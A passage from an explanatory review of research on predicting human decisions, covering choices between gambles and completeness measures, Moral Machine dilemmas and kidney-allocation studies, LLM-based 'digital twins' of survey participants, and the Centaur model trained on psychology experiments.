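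The researchers examined the ten choices on which Centaur's predictions had the largest advantage. In all ten, the participant had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was favored by a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the switch between the two strategies with a weighted average of them. The revised model's AIC was 71.7, so an equation with two parameters per participant fitted the choices as well as Centaur, a network with about 70 billion parameters.

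This is a good result for interpretable models, with two reservations. The researchers found the repair by looking at some of the choices they then scored it on, so 71.7 isn't a held-out result. They also conclude that people combine two simple strategies instead of following a weighted-additive one, but the equation doesn't show this. If σ is the share given to take-the-best, the four experts have weights of 1, 1 − σ/2, 1 − 3σ/4 and 1 − 7σ/8. The equation is therefore itself a weighted sum, and could equally describe a participant who weighs all four opinions but trusts the first expert more than the textbook weights allow.

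Turning a good predictor into a simple rule can also be much harder than it was here. Suppose a buyer accepts any car that has at least a certain number of desirable features, and we want to know which features count. With four features, there are only 16 possible lists of those that count, but with 40 there are more than a trillion. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) note in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that finding a list that fits the buyer's choices perfectly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. It is easy to find weights that fit the choices if each feature's weight can be any decimal number. Researchers may therefore predict the buyer's choices accurately but have no practical way to find the simple rule behind them.

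### Choices between gambles

Gambles are the most thoroughly studied fixed menu. A choice between $15 for certain and a 10% chance of $100 has no brand or color to consider, and payoffs and probabilities describe it completely. Theories of such choices form a series in which each allows more than the one before:

- *Expected value* multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. The gamble is worth $10, so the person should take the $15.
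- *Expected utility* first converts each payoff into its subjective worth, or utility. The second $50 may add less than the first.
- *Prospect theory* also converts the probabilities. If a person treats a 10% chance as though it were 20%, and values money in proportion to its amount, the gamble is worth $20 to them and they take it.

Researchers used to write a formula for each of these curves and fit it to a few dozen or at most a few hundred problems. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They paid participants according to one of their choices, picked at random, so the choices had real consequences.

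The researchers let neural networks learn the curves instead of proposing another formula. In the expected-utility version, a network turns each payoff into a utility. The rest of the calculation is fixed, and it multiplies each utility by its probability, adds the results, and applies the logit rule. The prospect-theory version adds a network for the probabilities. A freer version takes in one whole gamble and returns its value, and it need not multiply utilities by probabilities. The freest version takes in both gambles and returns a probability of choice, so the value of one gamble can depend on what the other offers. The researchers trained each version on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others.

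| Version | What it can learn | Problems on which it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A curve for payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Curves for payoffs and for probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use which | 84.15% |

The oldest idea in the table accounts for most of the correct predictions. Learning a curve for probabilities correctly predicts about nine more problems in a thousand, and removing all constraints adds another 25. These figures refer to the majority's choice on each problem, not to individual answers.

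The researchers also measured squared error in the predicted share of people choosing A, and the largest improvement again came from letting one gamble affect the value of the other. To find out why, they looked for problems on which the unconstrained network had the biggest advantage over the simpler theories. In many of these, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

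The model in the last row of the table is their attempt to build these findings into a theory that people can read. It has two utility curves, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small chances. Networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves are blended. If one gamble is plainly better, the model uses a fixed probability that it will be chosen instead of calculating one. The model predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. When it was fitted to individual participants, its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula for prospect theory.

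### Prediction competitions

Theorists can adjust a model until it fits known data, so Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and their colleagues ran open competitions in which entrants had to predict choices between gambles. The BEAST model (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) did very well in the 2015 competition. It combines the expected value of each gamble with the results of several kinds of simulated draws, some of them biased, as if the person choosing were imagining how each gamble might turn out. It doesn't assume utilities or distorted probabilities.

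*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the next competition, held in 2018. It had 270 problems, including 150 from 2015. Participants made some choices after feedback on earlier ones, and in some problems they did not know the probabilities. Seven entries combined psychology with machine learning by giving the learning algorithm both features suggested by psychological research and the predictions of an existing behavioral model.

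The winner, BEAST-GB, was a hybrid of this type. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. BEAST supplies inputs to the trees, which learn from data when to depart from BEAST.

Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST alone fell behind their unconstrained network as data grew. But Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB outperforms deep neural networks even on large datasets. BEAST therefore seems to work better as an input to a learning algorithm than as a complete model. In the version published in 2025, they likewise conclude that behavioral theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful or the theory predicts poorly by itself.

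### How much is left to predict?

To take the ceiling into account, Fudenberg and colleagues define the *completeness* of a theory as the share of the achievable improvement that it delivers:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

Suppose guessing gives an error of 0.25, the theory gives 0.16, and the best possible model with the same information gives 0.13. The theory has removed 0.09 of the 0.12 that any such model could remove, so it is 75% complete.

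The researchers estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table. When many people have answered exactly the same problem, the best single prediction for a new person is the average of the earlier answers, or the most common answer if the problem is a choice. The table requires no theory, but it can't predict answers to a problem that nobody has answered yet.

They first applied the measure to lotteries with two possible outcomes. For each of 50 lotteries, 179 students in Zurich had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered equal in value to it. The naive prediction was the lottery's expected value, and the theory was cumulative prospect theory, the standard modern form of prospect theory. They then applied the measure to games in which two players each pick one of three moves. The theory for these games assumes that some players move at random, others choose the best reply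 to random play, and others think further steps ahead.

| Task | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of lotteries (squared error) | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games in which no move is always worse than another (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games in which players could gain by cooperating in a way the theory does not predict | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
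| Games in which one move is clearly best against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

Prospect theory removes only about a third of the naive error, but this is 92% of the achievable reduction, because most of the error comes from students who value the same lottery differently. The theory of games has a lower error in the third row than in the second, but it achieves the same share of the possible reduction. Theories can do much worse on a task that looks simpler. When people tried to imitate a series of coin flips, a leading theory of how they misjudge randomness reduced the error in predicting the eighth flip by only 0.0008, or 14% of the achievable reduction.

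The same calculation can be applied roughly to Peterson and colleagues' results. If we take a coin toss as the naive prediction and the unconstrained network as the best possible model, expected utility is about 90% complete and prospect theory about 93%. These are upper limits, because a better network might exist.

A nearly complete theory can still improve with new information. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), the same researchers sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and predicted each group's choices separately. The lookup table's error was 55 with this grouping, compared with 66 for the whole sample. The two figures come from different sets of students and lotteries, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But knowing five of a person's earlier answers seems to improve predictions more than any further work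 on the theory's curves could.

### Crowded menus and new datasets

A logit model with fixed part-worths can mispredict choices even when it has every relevant fact. In the laptop example, a $200 price cut added 0.5 to a laptop's value, so if the part-worth changes evenly with price, a $10 cut adds 0.025. For two laptops that differ only by $10 in price, the model then predicts that 50.6% of shoppers will choose the cheaper one, though in reality nearly everybody would. The comparison is easy despite the small difference, but the model cannot represent this because it values each laptop separately. The mixture of theories handles such cases by using a fixed probability for plainly better gambles.

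Choices are harder to predict when a third option is added. Suppose shoppers split evenly between laptops A and B, and the shop then adds a copy of A in another color. All three have equal values, so the logit model predicts a third of the sales for each. More plausibly, B would keep its half and the two versions of A would split the other half. The error comes from McFadden's assumption that the random part of each laptop's appeal is independent of the others, but someone who likes A today will probably like its copy too. Later models, such as the nested logit, let similar options share some of this randomness.

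That repair does not help with the *attraction effect*, in which adding a laptop slightly worse than A in every respect makes A more popular. In a logit model with fixed values, a new option can only take buyers away from the others. A model can predict the effect only if the value it gives A depends on the rest of the menu.

A model fitted to one set of choices may also do worse on the next. In Peterson and colleagues' data, people exaggerated small probabilities much less than earlier studies had suggested, partly because the new problems were more varied. Cumulative prospect theory outperformed the original version when the researchers used only as much data as earlier experiments had, but did worse when they used the full dataset.

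Good results on one dataset are harder to interpret when a theory is flexible. Prospect theory's 92% could mean that it describes people well, or that its curves are flexible enough to fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore proposed also measuring a theory's *restrictiveness*, by fitting it to artificial data and seeing how badly it does. If a theory fits real choices well but most artificial data badly, its good fit is stronger evidence that it describes people.

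*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) combines this idea with a test of transfer. Einsiedler drew each theory's parameters from the range that a survey of earlier studies makes plausible, instead of fitting them to the Zurich students' answers. For lotteries with gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted to the data, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion kept only 3%. In that theory, people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of their expectations. The formulas alone excluded little conceivable behavior, and most of the restriction came from the parameter values.

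The 66% figure probably understates how well the literature predicts a new group. It is based on the average error of parameter values drawn at random, and averaging the predictions from many draws would give a squared error at least as low. Even so, much of prospect theory's success on these lotteries depends on seeing some of the answers first.

Hybrid models may transfer better, and Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB generalizes well across experimental contexts. But BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities as inputs. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) used verbal descriptions instead of numbers. Participants still chose between only two options, but they read, for instance, that one was appealing for its consistency but offered no surprisingly high rewards, while the other suited people who enjoy the excitement of a larger possible gain. The researchers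 tried several ways to apply BEAST, such as having a language model extract BEAST-like features from each description and then fitting a regression to them. On these problems, machine-learning models without any behavioral theory predicted choices better than the theory-driven ones.

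## How predictable are moral choices in a fixed dilemma?

A driverless car has lost its brakes. If it stays in its lane, it will kill a girl, an old woman and a dog, all crossing against the light. If it swerves, it will kill a baby, a woman and a dog, all crossing legally. The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at MIT, asked visitors what the car should do in dilemmas like this one. It collected about forty million decisions from people in over two hundred countries.

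The website uses twenty types of character, including a man, a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a cat. Each dilemma also specifies which group is in the car's path and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. In some dilemmas, one of the groups is inside the car.

The visitor gets no other facts, such as how fast the car is going or what the criminal did, and she can't choose a third outcome. Millions of dilemmas are possible, but in each one a person sees the same kinds of facts and clicks on one of two outcomes. The task is restricted, like the laptop choice, but it is about who should die, so the data can help show whether choice models do worse when a choice is moral.

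### Three choice models and a neural network

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It began with three choice models. Each gives both sides of the road a value, V, and uses the logit formula to turn the difference between the two values into a probability of saving one side.

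The first model adds up the values of the characters on a side:

V = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u₂₀n₂₀

Here n₁ is the number of characters of the first type, such as girls, and u₁ is the value of each. The researchers call this model "utilitarian" because it depends only on who survives. A utilitarian philosopher might object to the name, since the learned value of a girl can be higher than that of an old man.

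The second model ignores who the pedestrians are and applies two rules. A side loses value if the car must swerve to save it, and it loses value if its pedestrians are crossing illegally:

V = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂

Each f is 1 if the rule applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and each λ is the penalty, a negative number. The researchers call this model "deontological", after the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their outcomes. The third model, the "hybrid", adds the two formulas and has 22 weights.

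Suppose a girl is worth 0.6, a man or a woman 0.4, and the penalty for swerving is −0.3. The left side has a girl and a man, so its value is 1.0. The right side has two women and is in the car's path, so its value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The hybrid model then predicts that 62% of people will save the left side:

exp(1.0) / (exp(1.0) + exp(0.5)) = 0.62

If the two women are also crossing illegally, and the penalty for that is −1.0, the right side's value falls to −0.5 and the prediction rises to 82%.

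The researchers compared these models with a neural network that receives 42 numbers: how many of each character are on the left and on the right, which side the car is on, and what the signal shows. The hybrid model uses the same facts but must give a girl the same value wherever she appears. The network can respond to any combination of the facts and has over three thousand adjustable parameters.

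The researchers trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so the test used new combinations of characters. Accuracy in the table is the share of individual decisions a model predicts correctly. AUC measures how well the predicted probabilities rank the decisions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen decision that saved the left side had a higher predicted probability of saving the left than a randomly chosen decision that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

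| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Hybrid after four rounds of correction | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Lookup table of people's answers | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The lookup table predicts each dilemma's most common answer. Its score is higher than the best possible score for a model that knows nothing about the individual, because the researchers tested the table on the same answers they used to build it. If only one person had answered a dilemma, the table would automatically be right. The best possible score is therefore probably between 76.8% and 80.4%.

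Most of the accuracy comes from knowing which characters are on each side. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers on 12.5 million of these decisions, also tested a model that gave all twenty characters equal value. That model predicted only 57.1% of decisions. Accuracy rose to 63.0% when people had one value and animals another, and to 73.2% when each character had its own value.

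The network outperformed the choice models only with a great deal of data, around 100,000 decisions in the earlier paper. On samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, the choice models did very well, so a researcher with a few hundred participants would have had no sign that the hybrid model was missing anything.

### Correcting the model with the network

The network's lead of 1.2 percentage points over the hybrid model shows that people respond to something the hybrid leaves out. The obvious place to look is the dilemmas where the hybrid's predictions are furthest from people's answers. In the dilemma with the largest gap, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The hybrid predicted that 11.5% of visitors would let the people die, but according to the data, 99.4% of 649 visitors did.

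In all 44 similar dilemmas the researchers found, between 11.3% and 25.5% of visitors had let the people die. The network predicted 16.8% for the odd case. The hybrid's prediction was probably reasonable, and the recorded answers were wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the general problem with a formula. Let f be the true share of people who would choose an outcome, g the model's prediction, and y the share in the data, which equals f plus random noise with variance σ². Then on average

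(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

Only the first term on the right is due to the model, so sorting millions of dilemmas by the size of the error tends to pick out the ones with the most noise. The predictions of a network trained on enough data can be closer to f than y is, because the network learns from similar dilemmas as well as the one in question. The researchers therefore corrected the choice model where it disagreed with the network. They call this *Scientific Regret Minimization* because scientists should regret only avoidable errors.

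The example of the four people suggests a different fault from the one in the formula. With 649 independent answers, chance would move the result by only a few percentage points. In another dilemma, the network predicted that 44% would let the left side die, but none of the 1,124 recorded answers showed that choice. Such cases look more like faulty records, or one visitor clicking repeatedly, than random variation. The method handles them well, but if the network had smoothed away a real peculiarity of a single dilemma, the method would hide that too.

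Comparing the hybrid with the network was more useful. In one dilemma from the earlier paper, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. The choice model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, and the network predicted 80%. In fact, 78% did. The choice model had subtracted one penalty for swerving and another for crossing illegally, which together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seem to ignore these penalties when the choice is between a human and a pet.

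The researchers added a term for dilemmas that pit humans against animals. They found a similar problem with dilemmas that pit old against young, and realized that both contrasts belonged to a set of six that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas without telling visitors. Adding all six raised the accuracy to 76.0%. In three more rounds, the researchers added other contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and let the contrasts' weights depend on the signal and the car's lane. By then the choice model was as accurate as the network.

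An automatic search did less well, reaching 75.8% after starting with 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way combinations of the original ones. Whether a dilemma pits humans against animals depends on every character in it, so no combination of two or three characters can express it, but a person reading the dilemmas notices it at once. As in the research on clinicians, people made an important contribution by deciding what to count.

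The final model is easier to read than a network, but it has more than two hundred weights, and they have to be read together. For example, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, but the two are not nearly equal in the model because there is a separate weight of 1.034 for humans against animals.

### Three effects and their tests

The corrections also suggested three patterns in people's judgments. Searching a large dataset will turn up some patterns by chance, so the researchers registered their predictions in advance and tested them on about 2,000 new participants.

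The first was that people protect criminals less than other humans. In the experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the others. For example, when the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89% saved the ordinary man but only 65% saved the criminal.

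The second pattern concerns children who cross illegally. When the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally and an old woman was in the other lane, 66% of visitors to the website saved the girl. When a woman stood beside each of them, only 53% saved the girl's side. In a model that adds up values, the two women cancel out, so the percentage should not change. When the children were crossing legally, the extra adult made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that people excuse children who don't know better, but not an adult who crosses illegally with them.

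In the new experiment, the difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected one. However, a supplementary table in the preprint lists the higher figures under "with adult", which would reverse the effect. The main text and the website's data agree on the direction of the effect, so the table's column labels are probably swapped. Until someone confirms this, the second effect is less certain than the other two.

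The third pattern appears where there is no crossing signal, so nobody knows who is at fault. When the car was heading for a woman and a man was in the other lane, 55% of participants saved her, close to the 50% average of the results when she was crossing legally and illegally. When the car was heading for the man, only 14% saved him, compared with a corresponding average of 25%. Participants treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally. They treated a large person the same way when the choice was between that person and an athlete.

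### Predicting one person, or holding a vote

Each of these models predicts the same answer for everyone. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tried to predict each individual's answers. They first described the characters using 18 features that are more general, so that a female doctor counts as both female and a doctor. They then gave each person their own weight for every feature.

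A visitor answers only thirteen dilemmas in a typical session, so the model draws on the average of the visitor's group, as conjoint analysis does. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who gives extra weight to babies probably also gives extra weight to pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. It became more accurate as they increased the sample from 4 people to 128. A version that fitted each person separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one person's answers to predict another's. The full model also did better than versions that gave everyone the same weights, so people's answers contained some information about their personal values.

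Even perfect knowledge of someone's values would leave some choices unpredictable. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) simulated people who choose according to Kim's formula. A model given each simulated person's exact weights still mispredicted some choices, because the formula gives only the probability of each choice.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, instead wanted a car to settle a dilemma by consulting models of the public, as if holding an election. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their system learns a set of weights for each person, combines these into a single summary model, and applies a voting rule to the options the car faces.

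Their summary model gives each option an average value plus random variation of equal size. They proved that, with this assumption, the option with the highest average value wins, or at least ties for first place, under any of the common voting rules. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters, and the car only has to calculate each option's average value and pick the highest.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines the step that averages people's weights. Suppose seventy people give youth a weight of 1 and thirty give it −1. The average is 0.4, so the car will favor the younger person in every dilemma where only age differs, even though thirty people would always choose the opposite. Averaging may be a defensible way to make decisions, but the result doesn't describe those thirty people's preferences.

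### Choosing between kidney patients

Researchers have also fitted choice models to decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The method is the same as for choices between laptops, with years of life gained or number of dependents in place of price and battery life.

In one study that Noothigattu and colleagues describe, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight simplified types of patient. They used the answers to give each type a weight, so that a type chosen over another nine times out of ten has nine times its weight. They then used the weights to break ties between equally good ways of matching patients with donors. Noothigattu and colleagues object that even if 90% of people prefer the younger of two patients, society may not gain nine times as much by treating that patient. The difference could be small but obvious, just as most people would choose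 the cheaper of two otherwise identical laptops to save $10. The weights may therefore predict choices well but still be a poor measure of the benefit of treating each type of patient.

Kidney studies can also measure how often people contradict themselves, which the Moral Machine usually can't. Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, each with 60 pairs of patients per session. On pairs picked to be controversial, participants departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18% of the time on average. For the pair that divided people most evenly, two answers from the same person would differ roughly one time in five. These inconsistencies were rarely slips, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

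People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult or took longer over. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern on the Moral Machine, where American visitors took longer over dilemmas the model rated close to even. A choice model predicts inconsistency in such cases, so people with stable values can still sometimes contradict themselves.

But people's values may also shift. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to separate sessions by the same person, the models made significantly different predictions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines whether such differences reflect changed values or noise, using 1,410 participants and patients described by eight features. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Contradictory answers within a session are probably noise, but answers that agree within each session and differ between sessions suggest a change of mind.

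Fitted weights miss some of the reasoning that people describe in interviews. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked people to explain their kidney decisions. Some participants used a points system, which a weighted sum describes well, while others let one prominent feature decide the difficult cases. Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. Two of them changed their minds about dependents after the interviewer asked for their reasons.

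Another of the four came to use the number of hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A model fitted to this person's choices would show only a preference for patients who can work more, and so would a model fitted to the choices of someone who wants to reward economic contribution. The two people might agree on every pair of patients in the study but disagree on a new pair that listed quality of life separately.

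Four participants said they needed more information to make a firm judgment, and that this information could change their answer. They were in effect objecting to the restricted format. In a survey, they would still have had to click on a patient, and the model would have treated that click like any other.

### Does moral content make choices less predictable?

The neural network's accuracy of 76.8% on the 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions can't be compared directly with the 84.8% that another network reached on choices between gambles, because the two studies measured accuracy differently. The gamble study counted how often its network predicted the majority's choice on each problem, while the Moral Machine study counted how often its network predicted individual answers. If 70% of people choose the same option, a model that predicts that option scores 100% by the first method and 70%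 by the second.

A fairer comparison is how much of the possible improvement over a coin toss each theory achieves. With the neural network as the best possible model, the hybrid model achieves about 96% of that improvement (25.6 of 26.8 points). With the lookup table instead, it achieves about 84%. On gambles, expected utility and prospect theory achieved about 90% and 93%, with a network as the best possible model. These figures are rough and still rest on different ways of scoring, but they give no sign that moral choices are much harder to model than choices between gambles.

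The gamble study also gave people a chance to win real money, while visitors to the Moral Machine were playing an online game about imaginary deaths. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether those visitors took it seriously, and the odd records suggest that some did not. Careless answers would lower any model's accuracy, whatever the subject. Sivill also fitted Kim's model to the choices of about 200 people driving a virtual car, and it predicted 82% of the choices correctly. The higher figure shows how far scores can differ between two moral tasks, but not that virtual driving is easier to predict, because that task had fewer kinds of character and the model had weights for each individual.

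Product choices offer no better comparison. A model's held-out score of 85% on laptops can't be compared with the 86 to 88% consistency of Boerstler's participants, which measures people's own choices on three deliberately hard pairs. On the easy pairs, the same participants were about 99% consistent, so a clearly moral choice can be almost perfectly predictable. A proper test would ask the same people to choose between two laptops and between two patients. The laptop and patient pairs would have the same number of features and divide opinion to the same degree, and the test would repeat some pairs of each kind.

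The simple models of gambles and of Moral Machine dilemmas also made similar errors. Both valued each option separately, so they missed something that people saw by comparing the options. For gambles, the largest improvement came from letting the value of one option depend on the other. For the Moral Machine, the first correction was for dilemmas that offered a choice between saving humans and saving animals.

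The evidence suggests that moral content has little effect on how predictable choices are when the options and facts are fixed, but the mismatched tasks could easily hide a difference of a few percentage points.

Sivill also tried the reverse, keeping the moral content but using less uniform cases. He applied Kim's method to 20 dilemmas from another study, on subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Each dilemma still offered a fixed choice, but he no longer had a ready-made list of features to count, and the hard part was deciding which ones such different stories have in common. Accuracy rose as he added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the fitting procedure no longer converged.

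## How well do models predict non-moral judgments in open-ended tasks?

Sivill had to find features that twenty very different dilemmas have in common. Non-moral judgments can pose the same difficulty. People can readily rate how dangerous a chainsaw is, how healthy lentil soup is or how friendly nurses are. But nobody gives them a list of facts to base the rating on, and researchers don't know in advance which facts people will think of.

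### Word vectors as cues

One solution is to take the cues from text. A *word vector* is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a program calculates for a word from the other words that tend to appear near it. People write about chainsaws and axes in similar contexts, so the two words get similar vectors. The psychologists Sudeep Bhatia, Russell Richie and their colleagues use these numbers as the cues in a regression. Suppose people rate 200 objects for danger, and the researchers average the ratings for each object. The equation is then

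rating = a + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + b₃₀₀v₃₀₀

where each v is one of the numbers in the object's vector. This has the same form as Goldberg's models of clinicians, but no expert chose or coded the cues. The equation can predict a rating for any object that has a vector, including objects that nobody has rated.

With 300 weights and only 200 objects, an ordinary regression could fit any ratings perfectly, so such models need a penalty on large weights and a test on held-out objects.

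Even with a high correlation on held-out objects, the model would predict only average ratings, not how one person's rating will differ from another's. The weights for danger can't be used to predict healthiness, which needs new ratings and a new regression. The vectors also represent words rather than particular cases. Adding the vectors for the words in "a chainsaw with no chain" gives a vector close to the one for "chainsaw", though people would presumably rate the object as fairly harmless. A language model can process the whole description, and it can answer a new question without any ratings to learn from.

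### Digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model set up to answer as one particular person would. To simulate a shopper, researchers give the model a prompt containing a record of her earlier answers, followed by a new question and its possible answers. The record might include her age and income, her answers to a personality test, and which products she was willing to buy at various prices. The model's weights don't change, so all its information about her comes from the prompt.

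In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published a dataset for building such twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, which took each person about two and a half hours. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. Participants also completed 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgment and made 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a randomly chosen price.

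In a final session, the participants repeated the experiments and the purchase decisions. The researchers scored a yes/no answer as right or wrong, and a numerical answer as 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. People's second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of 81.7%. Twins given the rest of each person's record reached 72%, or 88% of people's own consistency.

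Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give three reasons for caution about this result. The language model's training data may have included these famous experiments. Nobody had compared the twins with simulations based only on demographic facts, and the twins had reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

The researchers therefore invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, luxury goods, news and job applications. Some questions, such as those about fairness, come close to moral judgment, but most do not. Altogether, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers compared participants' answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

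| What the language model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is a lenient measure here. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Random answers score 0.63, and a model with no information about the person scores 0.73. The full record raises that score by only 0.014, and its small advantage over the 14 demographic facts could be due to chance.

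The correlations are more informative because they show whether a twin gives a higher answer when its human counterpart does. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Some of that 4% may not come from information about individuals. A model given the same prompt for everybody can't tell people apart, but it still has a correlation of 0.08, probably because participants in some experiments saw different versions of the question.

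Inconsistent answers can explain only part of the shortfall. If people's answers to these questions had a retest correlation of 0.25, a perfect model of each person would still reach a correlation of 0.5. The ceiling for the new studies is unknown because participants did not take them twice.

Park and colleagues' simulations, based on two-hour interviews, seemed much better. Part of the difference comes from how the correlations were calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study calculated them across questions for each person, while theirs are across people for each question. If nearly everyone trusts scientists more than Congress, a model that gives the same answers for everybody will correlate well with each person's answers across questions, but its correlation across people will be zero.

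This doesn't explain everything, since interviews and survey answers also helped Park and colleagues' model match many more answers than demographic details did. But their model had each person's answers to other questions in the same survey, and someone's view on one kind of government spending is a good clue to their view on another. The 19 new studies were less similar to anything in the participants' records, which probably matters a great deal.

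Peng and colleagues also found patterns in the errors. The twins differed too little from one another and relied on stereotypes. They represented some groups better than others, showed ideological biases, and answered more rationally than people do.

### Group averages and purchase intent

A company launching a toothpaste may not care which customers like it, as long as enough of them do. Market researchers typically show the product to a few hundred people and ask how likely they are to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes a way to simulate such surveys with a language model. The researchers ask the model to react to the product in words rather than give a number. They then convert the reaction into a rating by measuring how similar it is to reference statements for points on the scale.

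A simulation can match the overall results of such a survey exactly while predicting individuals' answers no better than chance, just as predicting "wrong" for a random 70% of people reproduced the split over the friend's conduct. Accurate predictions of a group's purchase intent are therefore consistent with the low correlations in the table above.

The twins in the mega-study were not especially good at predicting averages either. On a typical outcome, their average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten randomly chosen people. Eight would be closer, because the standard error of an average of eight answers is about 0.35 standard deviations. That may be accurate enough for a rough guess at how a product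 will do, but not to replace a survey of several hundred people.

Researchers could also use twins to supplement human answers. Suppose a survey reaches only some of the people who have twins. If the twins of those who answered rate the product higher than the full set of twins does, the researchers can adjust the human average downward. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines this use with 12 experiments from *Twin-2K-500*. The possible gain in precision depends on the correlation between people's answers and their own twins' answers. In the standard method, the variance of the estimate falls by at most the square of that correlation, however many twins are used. At a correlation of 0.20, the reduction is at most 4%, so 96 people with twins would give an estimate about as precise as 100 people without them.

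Twins could also preserve the relationships between people's answers without matching any individual. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests, for instance, whether twins' answers to questions about the same personality trait correlate as people's do. This matters to a researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire, but passing the test wouldn't show that a twin resembles its human counterpart.

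### Centaur

Twins use a language model without further training. Centaur, which did so well at predicting choices between products with four expert ratings, was trained further on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) as a single model for any psychology experiment that can be described in words.

The researchers first converted the records of 160 experiments into text. This collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything one participant saw and did, such as choosing slot machine C, losing 8 points, and switching to B. The participants' tasks included gambling, taking memory tests, learning to classify objects, and picking the odd one out of three words.

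The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left the original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. They adjusted the new parameters to make the participants' actual responses more probable, ignoring how well the model predicted the rest of the text.

The researchers scored the model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each response participants made. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each option in a two-way choice a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives the chosen option 64% scores about 0.44.

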